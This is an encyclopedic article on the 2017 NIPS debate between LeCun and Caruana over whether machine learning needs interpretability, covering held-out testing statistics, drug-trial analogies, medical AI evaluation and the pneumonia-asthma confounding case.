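# The NIPS 2017 debate on whether interpretability is necessary in machine learning

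## The debate and the record of it

The NIPS 2017 interpretability debate was a public argument between four machine-learning researchers about whether machine learning needs interpretability, the degree to which people can understand how a model works or why it gives an output. It took place on 7 December 2017 in Long Beach, California, at the end of a symposium on interpretability at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, abbreviated NeurIPS since 2018), one of the field's main research meetings. Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, argued that machine learning can do without interpretability, and Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research argued that it can't. The other two speakers were Patrice Simard, also of Microsoft, and Kilian Weinberger of Cornell University.

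A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. By 2017 deep neural networks, which pass numbers through many layers of simple units, had become very good at recognising objects in pictures and words in speech, but their makers could seldom explain how a network had reached a particular answer. This seemed less acceptable in medicine, lending or driving than in sorting holiday photographs. People who wanted to use networks in those fields had to decide whether it was enough to measure how often a model was right, or whether somebody had to understand the model first.

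### Four terms and a paper about them

Suppose a bank has records of 10,000 old loans, each showing the applicant's income, debts and payment history, and whether the applicant repaid the loan. The bank trains a neural network on 8,000 of them. The trained network uses many thousands of internal numbers, called weights, to turn any new application into a probability of repayment. A loan officer can see each application and its probability, and she can print every weight, but she can't work out from them why one applicant got 0.83 and another 0.41. The network is a black-box model, meaning that people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow its inner working.

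The bank kept 2,000 loans out of the training, so it can use them for a held-out test. It uses the network to predict their outcomes, compares the predictions with what happened, and finds, say, 1,800 right. The bank should then expect about one error in ten among next year's applicants, but only if they resemble the old ones. Nobody has to look inside the network to do this, so the same test works for any model.

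The bank could also replace the network with a model that fits on a card: refuse anyone whose debts exceed half a year's income, refuse anyone who missed two payments in the past year, and accept everyone else. This is an inherently interpretable model, meaning that its makers designed it so that people can read everything it does. The officer can apply it by hand and object to any rule she thinks is foolish.

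Alternatively, the bank can keep the network and add a post-hoc explanation. After the network rejects an application, a separate program runs many slightly altered copies of it through the network, records how the answer changes, and reports that the applicant's debts counted most. The officer can then give the applicant a reason, but the program worked out that reason without looking inside the network, and it may poorly describe what the network did.

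By then, researchers had used "interpretable" to mean many different things. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the term. He divided its meanings into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else one can learn from it. He described three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the weights and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, weight and step has a meaning that can be explained in plain words. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, but nobody could give such a guarantee for deep networks.

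A model can easily have one of these properties without another. A linear model with thousands of heavily processed inputs has the proof behind it but is too big for anyone to hold in mind. Lipton therefore denied that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are inherently interpretable, because a long enough rule list can be harder to follow than a compact network. Even a single readable weight can mislead. In his example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

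Lipton was also wary of post-hoc explanation. It lets people keep an accurate black box, and it is the only kind of interpretability humans have, since we justify our decisions in words without knowing how our brains produced them. But people also produce justifications that are plausible and false. He pointed to admissions and hiring decisions that institutions attributed to "leadership" or "originality" and that often disguised racial or gender discrimination. If developers tune an explanation program to satisfy its audience, it could also produce plausible but false justifications.

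Lipton's account of why people want interpretability is the part of the paper most useful for following the debate. Computing a test score requires only the model's predictions and the right answers, so people who ask for more must care about something the score leaves out. One of his examples is a program that picks job applicants. The employer wants it to be productive, ethical and lawful, but nobody knows how to write ethics or legality into a formula for the program to optimise. Another example is a model used in conditions that differ from those in its training data. On this account, someone who thinks tests will always miss something needs interpretability much more than someone who thinks a better test could always capture what is missing.

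### Rahimi, LeCun and "alchemy"

The conference sold out during early registration, according to Greydanus (2017), a researcher who attended. Before the debate, Ali Rahimi of Google set people arguing with his speech accepting the Test of Time award for work he had done a decade earlier. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), he told the audience that "machine learning has become alchemy". He meant this partly as a compliment, since alchemists discovered metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines. But they also thought they could turn base metals into gold, and scientists later had to clear away two thousand years of their theories. Greydanus understood Rahimi's complaint to be that researchers put too much work into raising scores on standard datasets and too little into finding out why things go right or wrong. KDnuggets' *NIPS 2017 Key Points & Summary Notes* (2017) reports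 that people talked about the speech for the rest of the conference.

LeCun replied in writing within about a day, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison insulting and wrong. His main argument was historical, that engineers built telescopes before there was a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics, aeroplanes before the aerodynamics of flight, and computers before computer science. He thought theory came later because theorists prefer simple phenomena and won't take on a complicated one until it has become practically important.

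LeCun also thought Rahimi's attitude had already done damage. He wrote that the field had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, even though they worked well in many situations, because nobody could prove that their training would converge on a good solution. He compared the researchers who preferred methods with proofs to a man who looks for his car keys under the street light, knowing that he lost them somewhere else. He still called understanding a good thing, mentioned the workshops he had organised to bring mathematicians to deep learning, and told Rahimi to work on the theory if he found it lacking.

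The quarrel soon became less heated. According to Synced, Rahimi replied six hours later that the rigour he wanted meant "simple experiments, simple theorems". LeCun agreed that these were useful for teaching, but warned that there might be no simple theorems about neural networks, just as physicists have no general formula for the motion of three bodies under each other's gravity.

This exchange and the interpretability debate were about different questions, although people at the time read the exchange as the start of that debate. Rahimi asked why this way of training networks works, when it fails, and what could be proved about it. The symposium was mostly about individual trained models, such as why a network refused a particular applicant and whether it would refuse others for the same bad reason. *My NIPS write up*, an account of the conference by the data scientist datapythonista,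 treats the speech and the debate as raising a single question: whether understanding matters or only the error on new data. Synced also conflates the lack of theory with the lack of interpretability.

Answering one question does not necessarily answer the other. A statistician may fully understand how linear models train and still be unable to make sense of one with 5,000 inputs. The bank's card is readable even if the bank found its rules by trial and error, without a theorem to support them. Lipton's algorithmic transparency is close to what Rahimi wanted, but it is only one of the things people call interpretability.

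The distinction also limits what LeCun's historical examples show. James Watt built his steam engines without a theory of thermodynamics, but a mechanic could open one, find a stuck valve and replace it. Deep networks in 2017 lacked a theory and, for most purposes, inspectable parts as well. The examples show that useful inventions often precede theory, but not that it is safe to rely on a particular machine nobody can inspect. Defending that reliance requires an argument about testing, which LeCun made in the debate.

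### The symposium

Andrew Gordon Wilson, Jason Yosinski, Patrice Simard, Rich Caruana and William Herlands organised the symposium, titled "Interpretable Machine Learning". Their call for papers asked for abstracts of two to four pages by 20 October. They wanted methods that are interpretable from the start, methods that give insight into existing models, and perspectives for or against interpretability in general. Their own announcement nonetheless favoured interpretability. On the official symposium page, NeurIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, they wrote that black-box models "will not suffice" for safe self-driving cars, because engineers need to understand the cars' rare but serious mistakes. They also hoped for scientific gains. For example, by studying what a crime-prediction model had learned, researchers might find out something about the causes of crime and then design better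 policy or a better model.

The proceedings, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues, 2017), list 25 papers. Judging by their titles, most presented a technique or an application, on subjects as varied as the Amazon catalogue, plant stress and the retina. A few addressed more general questions, such as how far human judgement can be used to evaluate interpretability. None of the titles indicates an argument against interpretability, so opposition came mainly from the debate on stage, where the organisers had arranged for it.

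The programme started at 2 p.m., and its last timed slot was at 8 p.m. *NIPS 2017* (hindupuravinash, 2017), a GitHub list of links to the conference's slides and videos, gives the running order. Bernhard Schölkopf talked about causality and Kiri Wagstaff about discovery in large collections of images. A talk on the hidden cost of calibration followed (a model is calibrated when events to which it gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time). Caruana then moderated a panel that included Lipton. After that, Victoria Krakovna spoke on interpretability for AI safety, Jenn Wortman Vaughan on measuring interpretability and Jerry Zhu on debugging. The debate came last. The organisers also launched a challenge in explainable machine learning that day.

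Greydanus put the audience for the whole symposium at more than 3,000. This is one person's estimate, and it is not known how many people were still there in the evening. He was working on an explainable AI project, so he had reason to notice interest in the subject, but he also counted two further workshops on interpretability that week and thought interpretability was a central issue of the conference.

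### The motion and the speakers

The organisers had announced a moderated debate in which speakers would present arguments on each side of "key topics chosen prior to the symposium", and questions could follow each argument. They didn't specify the topics in the announcement. NeurIPS's official listing, *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), contains little beyond that title, which misspells LeCun's name. It includes no motion, moderator or result.

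Accounts from the weeks afterwards agree in substance that the question was whether interpretability is necessary for machine learning. Krakovna paraphrased it as "do we even need interpretability?" in *Deep Safety* (2017), her report on the conference for the Future of Life Institute. Neither version establishes the exact wording of the motion, if there was a formal one. The wording matters because "necessary" could mean necessary for every model, for models that make medical decisions, or for the progress of the field. Someone might accept that a hospital must be able to read its risk model but see no such need in a program that plays Go. "Interpretability" is no more definite, for the reasons Lipton had given the year before. Two debaters who understood these words differently could therefore disagree while both defending true claims.

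The official title has only three names, but hindupuravinash lists four speakers: LeCun, Weinberger, Simard and Caruana. The list is informal and contains at least one error, crediting the calibration talk to Schölkopf although the linked slides have Weinberger's name in their file name. The slides place Weinberger on the programme earlier the same day, and commentary from January 2018 also mentions four speakers on the stage, so we can be fairly confident that he was the fourth debater.

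Weinberger's side is less certain. LeCun argued against the necessity of interpretability and Caruana argued for it. Four speakers suggest two pairs, the list places Weinberger next to LeCun and Simard next to Caruana, and Simard had organised the symposium with Caruana. These details fit the common belief that Weinberger argued on LeCun's side, but this is an inference, since neither the official listing nor hindupuravinash assigns the four men to teams.

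The same documents do not identify the moderator. Caruana moderated the afternoon panel but debated in the evening, so someone else presumably moderated the debate. Krakovna and datapythonista both wrote about the debate soon afterwards, and neither mentions a vote or a winner. There may have been no vote.

### What survives

The fullest record of the debate is a video, which datapythonista and hindupuravinash both link to on YouTube. Another copy was posted on Vimeo. Someone summarised the arguments on Twitter during the debate, and at least some of the early commentary relied on that thread. It is weak evidence for anyone's exact words, because such threads keep the striking lines but leave out the tone, the qualifications and whatever the speaker said just before. No transcript seems to have been published. The attendees' written accounts are short. Krakovna gave the debate a couple of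 sentences, datapythonista wrote a little more, and Greydanus wrote about the symposium without describing the debate.

The speakers' own writing is a better guide to their considered views, though they may not have said the same things on stage. LeCun's answer to Rahimi shows how he thought about working systems that lack a theory, but it concerns methods and never mentions the interpretability of individual models. Caruana's writing is more relevant. In February 2017, ten months before the debate, he gave a talk on machine learning in health care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017), the abstract of that talk, states that the most accurate methods tend to be the hardest to understand, and that while this remains so, using them in critical applications can be dangerous, however accurate they are.

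LeCun argued in the debate that if careful trials show that a system works, people can use it without knowing how it works. Caruana argued that tests miss some faults because the test data contain the same misleading patterns as the training data, and that people find these faults only if they can see how the model works.

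## The argument that testing is enough

LeCun's main example was drug testing. A company tries a new drug on animals, then on a few people, then on many. It stops a trial early if too many patients die or if the drug is clearly working. Regulators approve the drug based on the results, without requiring an explanation of how it works. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists discovered, around 1970, how it works. LeCun argued that testing is also what matters in the end for programs, and said he would rather have good predictions than an interpretable model.

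Caruana responded with the example of a model for pneumonia patients that had learned a dangerous rule from accurate records. LeCun conceded only that careful testing is necessary. Weinberger presumably had his own arguments that testing is enough, but people who wrote about the debate in the following weeks seem to have recorded only LeCun's.

Scherer (2017) had already made the comparison with drugs six months earlier, in *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*. He pointed out that Edward Jenner vaccinated people against smallpox in the 1790s, when nobody had discovered viruses and the leading theory blamed disease on bad-smelling fumes. Doctors still prescribe tricyclic antidepressants for depression and nerve pain with only hypotheses about why they help. Scherer thought people can live with drugs they don't understand because governments make companies test them so heavily,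 and he wanted companies to test opaque AI rigorously before selling it. He doubted that AI would ever get a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, and expected courts to put pressure on companies to test instead. He also expected long and costly testing to favour the largest companies, as it does in the drug industry.

Put in steps, and in words that are not LeCun's own, the argument is:

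1. People who rely on a system need it to give good results and do little harm.
2. Careful tests can establish, before anyone relies on the system, how good its results will be and how much harm it will do.
3. Once tests have established this, knowing how the system works gives people no further reason to rely on it or to refuse it.
4. So people may rely on a system that has passed careful tests, even if nobody knows how it works.

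The aspirin example is evidence for step 3. Most of the difficulty is in step 2, and part of it is statistical, so one can calculate how much testing the argument requires.

### How much a clean test proves

The bank's network got 200 of its 2,000 held-back loans wrong, so its true error rate on similar applicants very probably lies between 8.7 and 11.3 per cent. A couple of thousand cases are plenty for measuring an error that common, but measuring rare errors takes far more.

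Suppose a system fails on each case with an unknown probability p, and a tester runs n independent cases without seeing a failure. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which would be very low if p were large, so the tester can rule out large values of p. By convention, she rules out every value that would produce no failures less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest remaining value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the largest remaining value is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

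After 1,000 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails at most 0.3 per cent of the time. To lower that bound to one in a million, she needs about three million trials without a failure. If a specialist has to spend a minute checking each answer, that is 25 years of full-time work. If the system fails once, the bound after n trials rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so she needs about 4.7 million trials. The 95 per cent confidence means that a tester who always uses this method will state too low a bound at most one time in twenty.

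The calculation also depends on several conditions that the tester can't confirm from the results. The trials have to be independent. A thousand video frames from ten car journeys are closer to ten trials than to a thousand, and ten trials without a failure only put an upper bound of about 26 per cent on the failure rate. Somebody has to recognise each failure. The model has to stay the same after the test, so a company that retrains it every month strictly speaking has to start counting again each time. The tester also mustn't have used the same cases to choose the model. If the bank trains twenty networks and keeps the one that does best on the 2,000 loans, part of that network's score is luck.

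Above all, the test cases have to come from the same population as the cases the system will meet in use. For example, a model that reads chest X-rays might never fail on images from a hospital's fixed scanner but fail on one in five from a portable scanner. If 1 per cent of the hospital's images are portable ones, the average failure rate is 0.2 per cent. The model then has about one chance in seven of getting through 1,000 random cases without a mistake, and if it does, the hospital will correctly report an upper bound of 0.3 per cent. If a second hospital buys the model and uses portable scanners for 30 per cent of its patients, the model will fail on 6 per cent of cases there, twenty times the bound, even though the first hospital made no error in its test or arithmetic.

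This difference between the cases in the test and the cases in use is called distribution shift. A defender of testing can rightly reply that the second hospital should have run its own test, or that the first should have tested portable images separately. A few dozen portable images would have exposed the fault, but someone would have had to suspect the scanner first. Patients can be divided into groups in so many ways that a tester can't collect 1,000 cases for each group.

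Testing can miss rare but serious errors even when conditions stay the same. The NeurIPS symposium's organisers had such errors in mind when they wrote about self-driving cars. American drivers cause roughly one death for every 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless car does no worse, a company would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars, driving day and night at 40 miles an hour, more than eight years, and engineers will want to change the software long before then. An average error rate also hides how much damage each error does. A model that makes a ten-million-dollar mistake once in 10,000 cases costs an average of $1,000 a case, yet it has a 90 per cent chance of passing a test of 1,000 cases without a fault.

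*In Code We Trust?* (Bau, 2017), written eleven days after the debate with the quarrel between LeCun and Rahimi in mind, made a broader case against relying on tests. Bau reported that many of his physician friends regard a rigorous trial as the ultimate proof that something is useful, whatever the theory behind it. He answered that a system with only 1,000 bits of input can receive 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different inputs, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no test can cover a significant share of them.

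This objection to sampling is weaker than it looks, because the rule of three does not depend on the size of the input space. A pollster who questions 1,000 randomly chosen voters learns about as much about a country of 300 million as about one of three million. Bau's number does show that a system with a good average can still fail badly on many particular inputs, which matters when somebody is looking for them. His other argument is stronger, because a sample describes the future only if the world stays the same. Bau pointed out that people constantly change their businesses, governments and technology, and that adversaries try to beat every new system as soon as it appears. Borrowers who learn that the bank's network counts card debt against them will move the debt elsewhere before they apply. Bau concluded that tests are enough in a small world that never changes, and that elsewhere code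 should also follow rules people can understand.

A few problems come close to Bau's small, fixed world. Go has an astronomical number of positions, but its rules never change, and a program can easily play millions of games against itself. Three million trials are feasible there, and they test the program under the same rules it will face in use. In medicine, each new trial may harm a patient, so running three million isn't feasible.

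### Drug trials and held-out tests

The remark about medicine drew the sharpest criticism. In January 2018 a statistician who knew the debate from the Twitter summary wrote that LeCun's account of clinical trials was wrong by the standards of a first course in statistical design. As he understood it, LeCun had described a trial as trying something and hoping that not too many people die. He objected that trials have a design, and that the people running them plan for deaths and side effects and stop the trial if too many patients die. He added that neither design nor ethics had been noticeable in predictive AI.

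Another reader, who seems to have watched the recording, defended LeCun. LeCun had mentioned the stages, beginning with animals, and had said that researchers stop a trial when too many patients die or when the treatment is too successful. The summary had left out these qualifications. The statistician accepted that this is a risk of relying on an excerpt, but stood by his point about design and ethics.

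The correction answers the charge that LeCun didn't know what a trial is, but it also makes his argument more demanding. If the stages and stopping rules are part of why people can trust a drug they don't understand, the comparison covers only models tested in the same way. In 2017 the usual evidence for a model was a held-out test, which measures only agreement with old records. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to the new treatment or the usual one and compare the outcomes to learn what difference the new treatment makes. A model can agree with the records almost perfectly and still make no difference to patients, because doctors ignore it or already know what it predicts.

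Medicine also keeps monitoring drugs after the trial, and aspirin shows why. In the early 1980s, more than eighty years after aspirin went on sale, epidemiologists linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from viral infections. No trial of ordinary size would have found the link. By the rule of three, even a trial of 3,000 patients with no cases of a side effect can't rule out a rate of one in 1,000. The case doesn't favour interpretability, though, because pharmacologists had known for about ten years how aspirin relieves pain and still hadn't foreseen the danger to children. Doctors found it by comparing sick children who had taken aspirin with others who hadn't. For LeCun's analogy to hold, somebody has to keep tracking harms after the product is on sale.

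Companies sometimes test medical AI this way. In the Swedish MASAI trial, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 106,000 women who came for breast screening. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. For half the women, chosen at random, an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk, then sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. The clinics found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the system and 5.0 without it, and radiologists did 44 per cent less reading. The extra cancers could have been harmless, so the researchers also tracked how many women developed cancer between screenings. In their 2026 results, about 1.6 women per 1,000 did so with the system and 1.8 without, so the women screened with AI were no worse off. The trial is a very good example for LeCun's argument because nobody had to understand the network to run it. It required about a hundred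 thousand women and about five years.

Most products have much less evidence to support them. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, reviewed the public summaries of 691 devices that the FDA had cleared up to 2023. Nearly half of the summaries didn't state the study design, and only six reported data from a randomised trial. A summary may leave out a study that took place, so these figures reflect reporting as well as testing. Still, the law doesn't require most such devices to undergo the testing that a drug does. The maker usually has to show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

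Unlike pills, software also changes over time. Aspirin has been the same molecule since 1899, but FDA guidance issued in December 2024 lets a manufacturer describe planned updates to a model in advance and then make them without a new application each time. These updates keep the model from becoming outdated, but the manufacturer then relies on evidence about an earlier version. Outside medicine, a company can usually deploy a model without a randomised trial.

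People who cite the drug analogy to defend the black boxes now in use are mostly claiming more than it supports. The analogy supports relying on careful testing, which few industries do. LeCun could accept this without giving up his position, because he argued that testing would be enough and conceded on stage that it has to be careful.

### Later defences

The philosopher Alex John London later gave this position its best-known form in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He traced the demand for explanation to Aristotle's idea that an expert, unlike someone with only experience, knows why his methods work. London thought this described medicine poorly, because doctors prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without knowing why it works, and much medical theory is incomplete or later turns out to be wrong. In his view, people who insist on explanations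 may choose a system with a plausible explanation over one that gives better results.

Cardiology shows how a convincing explanation can lead doctors to harm patients. In the 1980s doctors knew that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack often come before sudden death, and they had drugs that suppressed them. Many doctors prescribed the drugs because the mechanism seemed clear. When researchers ran a randomised trial, more patients died on the drugs than on the placebo. Every specialist could follow the explanation, but only the trial revealed that the treatment was killing people. This example supports LeCun's side better than aspirin does, because aspirin shows only that people can do without an explanation. Even with such histories in mind, London wanted regulators to limit each system to the specific tasks for which it has been shown to be accurate and reliable, rather than accept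 any accurate model.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) replied in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence* that patients benefit from a model only through a doctor who reads its output and decides what to do. If doctors distrust or misread an opaque model, a slightly less accurate one that they understand may do patients more good. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on held-out tests, where no doctor takes part. It is less of a problem for London if the test is a trial like the Swedish one, in which radiologists worked with the system, because the result already reflects how they used its output. Researchers could settle many of these disagreements by testing opaque and interpretable models in the same trial.

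Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford University, made the case more bluntly in *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. He said that nobody fully knows how most of the 4,900 routinely prescribed drugs work, and that "judicious testing should be enough" for models too. He compared a model to a weather report, which people use without asking for a causal explanation. He also described a hospital model that predicted deaths partly from visits by a priest. Doctors might distrust the model once they saw this, but he thought they would be wrong to, because the prediction was accurate and helped them decide when to call the family. For that purpose, he argued, a doctor needs to know only that the model was right nine of the last ten times.

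Weather forecasting is a favourable case for testing, because forecasters find out the next day whether they were right and have thousands of results after a few years. A hospital has to wait longer and sees fewer cases. Nine successes in ten, taken literally, are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 56 to over 99 per cent. The priest is also an awkward example, because if staff have already sent for one, they probably don't need a model to tell them that the patient is dying. Shah himself made a large exception. Stanford HAI quotes him as saying that when a model automatically denies people jobs, bail, loans, health programmes or housing, the law should require a causal explanation to ensure that the decisions are fair.

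The statistician Cassie Kozyrkov, in *Let’s talk about interpretability, transparency, explainability, and the trust headache*, asked readers to choose between spaceships and said that she would trust careful testing. She also compared a model to a calculus student. A teacher sets new problems to find out whether the student has learned the subject or memorised the textbook, and doesn't need to examine the student's brain. The comparison explains why a tester has to hold data back from training. It helps less with distribution shift, because the teacher's new problems come from the same syllabus, while next year's borrowers may differ from those in the training data.

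Philosophers have a name for the general idea. Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can say how the process works. Someone who reads a good thermometer knows the temperature even if she knows nothing about mercury. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) applied this to computers in *Grounds for Trust* and called the result computational reliabilism. They listed four kinds of evidence that a program is reliable: formal checks of the program and comparison of its results with the world, analysis of whether the results survive changes in the assumptions, the record of earlier successes and failures with similar methods, and the judgement of experts. Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) extended the argument to medical AI in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*

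This is a stronger position than trust in a single test score. An expert who knows that hospitals use different scanners can object to a test that includes only one. But her objection relies on knowledge about X-rays, and perhaps on guesses about how the model reads them, so the distinction between testing a model and understanding it becomes less clear. Reliabilism also has an old difficulty, which philosophers call the generality problem. Any single prediction belongs to many processes at once. The X-ray model is very reliable on X-rays from the first hospital and quite unreliable on portable X-rays, and a doctor with one portable image needs to know which description to use. Reliabilism gives no general answer, and neither does the rule of three, since the tester has to choose the population before applying it.

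In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) accepted that people mostly treat machine learning as reliabilists would, and that this may be enough for knowledge. But they argued that it is not enough for acting on a model's output when the decision needs a moral justification, and that people then have to build a process of human review around the model. Durán and Jongsma concede much of this, holding that a reliable result gives a doctor good reason to believe it, but that she must still deliberate about what to do.

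### Problems nobody has fully specified

Some months before the debate, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) accepted part of the case LeCun would make there. They wrote in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that many systems need no explanation, such as programs that place advertisements, sort post by postal code or keep aircraft from colliding. In their view, a system may need no explanation because a bad result has no significant consequences, or because people have studied the problem so well, and validated the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust it even though it isn't perfect. The aircraft system shows that high stakes alone don't create a need for interpretability.

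They argued that the need for interpretability comes from incompleteness, meaning that people have failed to write down everything they want from the system or everything that could go wrong. They distinguished this from uncertainty. A radar operator may be unsure where a missile is, but she can calculate how unsure she is. Error from a small sample is also a form of uncertainty, and the rule of three quantifies it. Incompleteness produces a bias of unknown size, and more trials won't reveal it if they measure the wrong thing.

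One of Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples is a clinical system that controls cholesterol. Its designers score it on the cholesterol levels its treatments should produce but forget to ask whether patients will keep taking the treatments. The system could pass three million trials on that score and still recommend a treatment that half the patients abandon. Another example is discrimination. A bank can check a loan model for bias against the groups it has thought of, but engineers who built numerical representations of words didn't think to look for gender bias and found it only afterwards. Doshi-Velez and Kim also thought that complex tasks are almost never completely testable, since nobody can list every situation in which the system might fail.

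The cholesterol system shows how step 2 of the numbered argument can fail even with unlimited data. People need good results (step 1), but a tester can measure only the results that somebody has defined. A defender of testing can fairly answer that once someone names the omission, the tester can measure it, for example by running a trial that counts how many patients keep taking their pills. The same is true of the portable scanner and of any bias that someone has put into words. On this account, interpretability is needed only until someone thinks of the problem.

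The two sides still disagree about how people discover gaps in their tests. People might read the model, or they might watch what happens after it goes into use, as doctors did when they linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome. Doshi-Velez and Kim claimed only that explanations are one way to make such gaps visible, and they offered no experiment showing how often this works. Watching requires no understanding of the model, but people find the fault only after it has harmed someone.

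## The argument that errors hide from tests

The pneumonia model in Caruana's reply to LeCun was an accurate neural network that he and his colleagues had trained in the 1990s. It almost certainly learned that people with asthma are less likely to die of pneumonia, and testing it on more records of the same kind would only have confirmed this pattern. The researchers became suspicious because they could read the rules in a second model trained on the same data.

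Caruana (2017) had already drawn a general lesson from the case in slides for a talk in August, before the debate. He imagined a model trained on a million patients that reaches an AUC of 0.95 on test data. AUC here is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Caruana argued that it would not be safe to use such a model on real patients until a human expert could understand and edit it.

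### The pneumonia project

The project aimed to save money and hospital beds by identifying pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home with antibiotics. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults treated at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. The records gave 46 findings for each patient, such as age, heart rate and asthma, along with whether the patient had died in hospital. About 11 per cent had. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

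Cooper and colleagues scored each model by how many of the patients it picked as likely survivors had died. When a model picked about 30 per cent of the patients, fewer than 1.5 per cent of those it picked had died, and the eight models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other. They already called the neural network, which had about 600 weights, a black box and warned that it was difficult to see what it had learned or to add medical knowledge to it.

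Another of the eight was a rule learner, a program that searches the records for rules of the form "if these findings, then this outcome". *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives an example of a rule that predicts low risk if the patient is under 23 and has more than a certain level of oxygen in the blood.

The rule learner produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The researchers showed it to the doctors on the project, who, as Caruana told it in 2017, decided that the pattern was probably real. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so they admitted asthmatics at once, often to intensive care. Asthmatics also pay attention to their breathing and probably come to hospital sooner. Early arrival and intensive treatment had brought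 the asthmatics' death rate below everyone else's.

The network was trained on the same records, so the researchers assumed that it had also learned that asthma lowers risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) lists several ways to repair this, such as retraining the network without asthmatics. The team gave up the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment, and a network that had learned from their good results might recommend sending them home. The team instead used logistic regression, which adds up weighted findings. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the weight and change it. Logistic regression predicted less well on one of the project's datasets, with an AUC of 0.77 compared with the network's 0.86.

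The evidence for this famous story is thin. The papers from 1995 and 1997 list asthma among the variables but don't print the rule, so the account depends on what Caruana and his co-authors wrote some twenty years later. The explanation rests on the doctors' judgement, and Caruana reports no measurement of how much extra care the asthmatics received. Other writers have made the story neater. Aaron Bornstein, for example, wrote in Nautilus that the rule instructed doctors to send asthmatics home and that intensive care for them was hospital policy. But the rule concerned only their risk, and the records came from many hospitals, which are unlikely to have shared one policy.

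### Why the held-out test misses it

An example with invented numbers shows why a held-out test misses the fault. Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 pneumonia patients, 1,000 of them asthmatic. Its doctors put the asthmatics in intensive care, where 5 per cent of them die. If they had stayed at home, 20 per cent would have died. The other 9,000 patients get ordinary hospital care, and 10 per cent die.

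Researchers train a model on 7,000 of the patients and hold out 3,000 for testing, including 300 asthmatics. The model predicts that 5 per cent of the asthmatics will die, or about 15 of the 300, and about 15 did. It predicts 10 per cent for the other patients, which is also accurate. The hospital then uses the model to send home everyone whose predicted risk is below 6 per cent. The next 1,000 asthmatics go home, and 200 of them die instead of the predicted 50.

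Even three million records would only have let the researchers measure the 5 per cent more precisely. The problem is confounding, a misleading association that arises because a third factor, here the treatment, affects the outcome. The patients in the test had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so the test measured how many asthmatics die with that care. This differs from the case of the hospital that bought an X-ray model and used it on images from a different scanner, because here the patients can be the same sort of people as before, and the hospital itself changes their treatment by acting on the predictions.

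Correcting the model would even lower its test score. If a doctor changes the model so that it gives asthmatics a 20 per cent risk, it will predict 60 deaths among the 300 held-back asthmatics, when only 15 died. Researchers who choose models by test score would therefore choose the dangerous model over the corrected one.

Caruana pointed out that the uncorrected model is right for some purposes. An insurance company predicting how many of its customers will die, given the care they normally get, should use the lower figure for asthmatics. The same model would be dangerous in a hospital, but its test score would be no different, so somebody has to check whether what it has learned suits its intended use.

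### An additive model of the same patients

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a more accurate kind of readable model. An additive model computes a separate contribution from each finding and adds them up. Theirs also included some pairs of findings:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the patient's probability of death, and the left-hand side is its log odds, a scale on which contributions can be added. The baseline β₀ is about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10 per cent. Each fⱼ is a curve for one finding, so a doctor can see from the graph for age how much being 80 adds to the risk. Each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of findings and appears as a coloured map. The map for age and cancer shows that cancer adds most to the risk of the youngest patients. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there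 are no pair terms.

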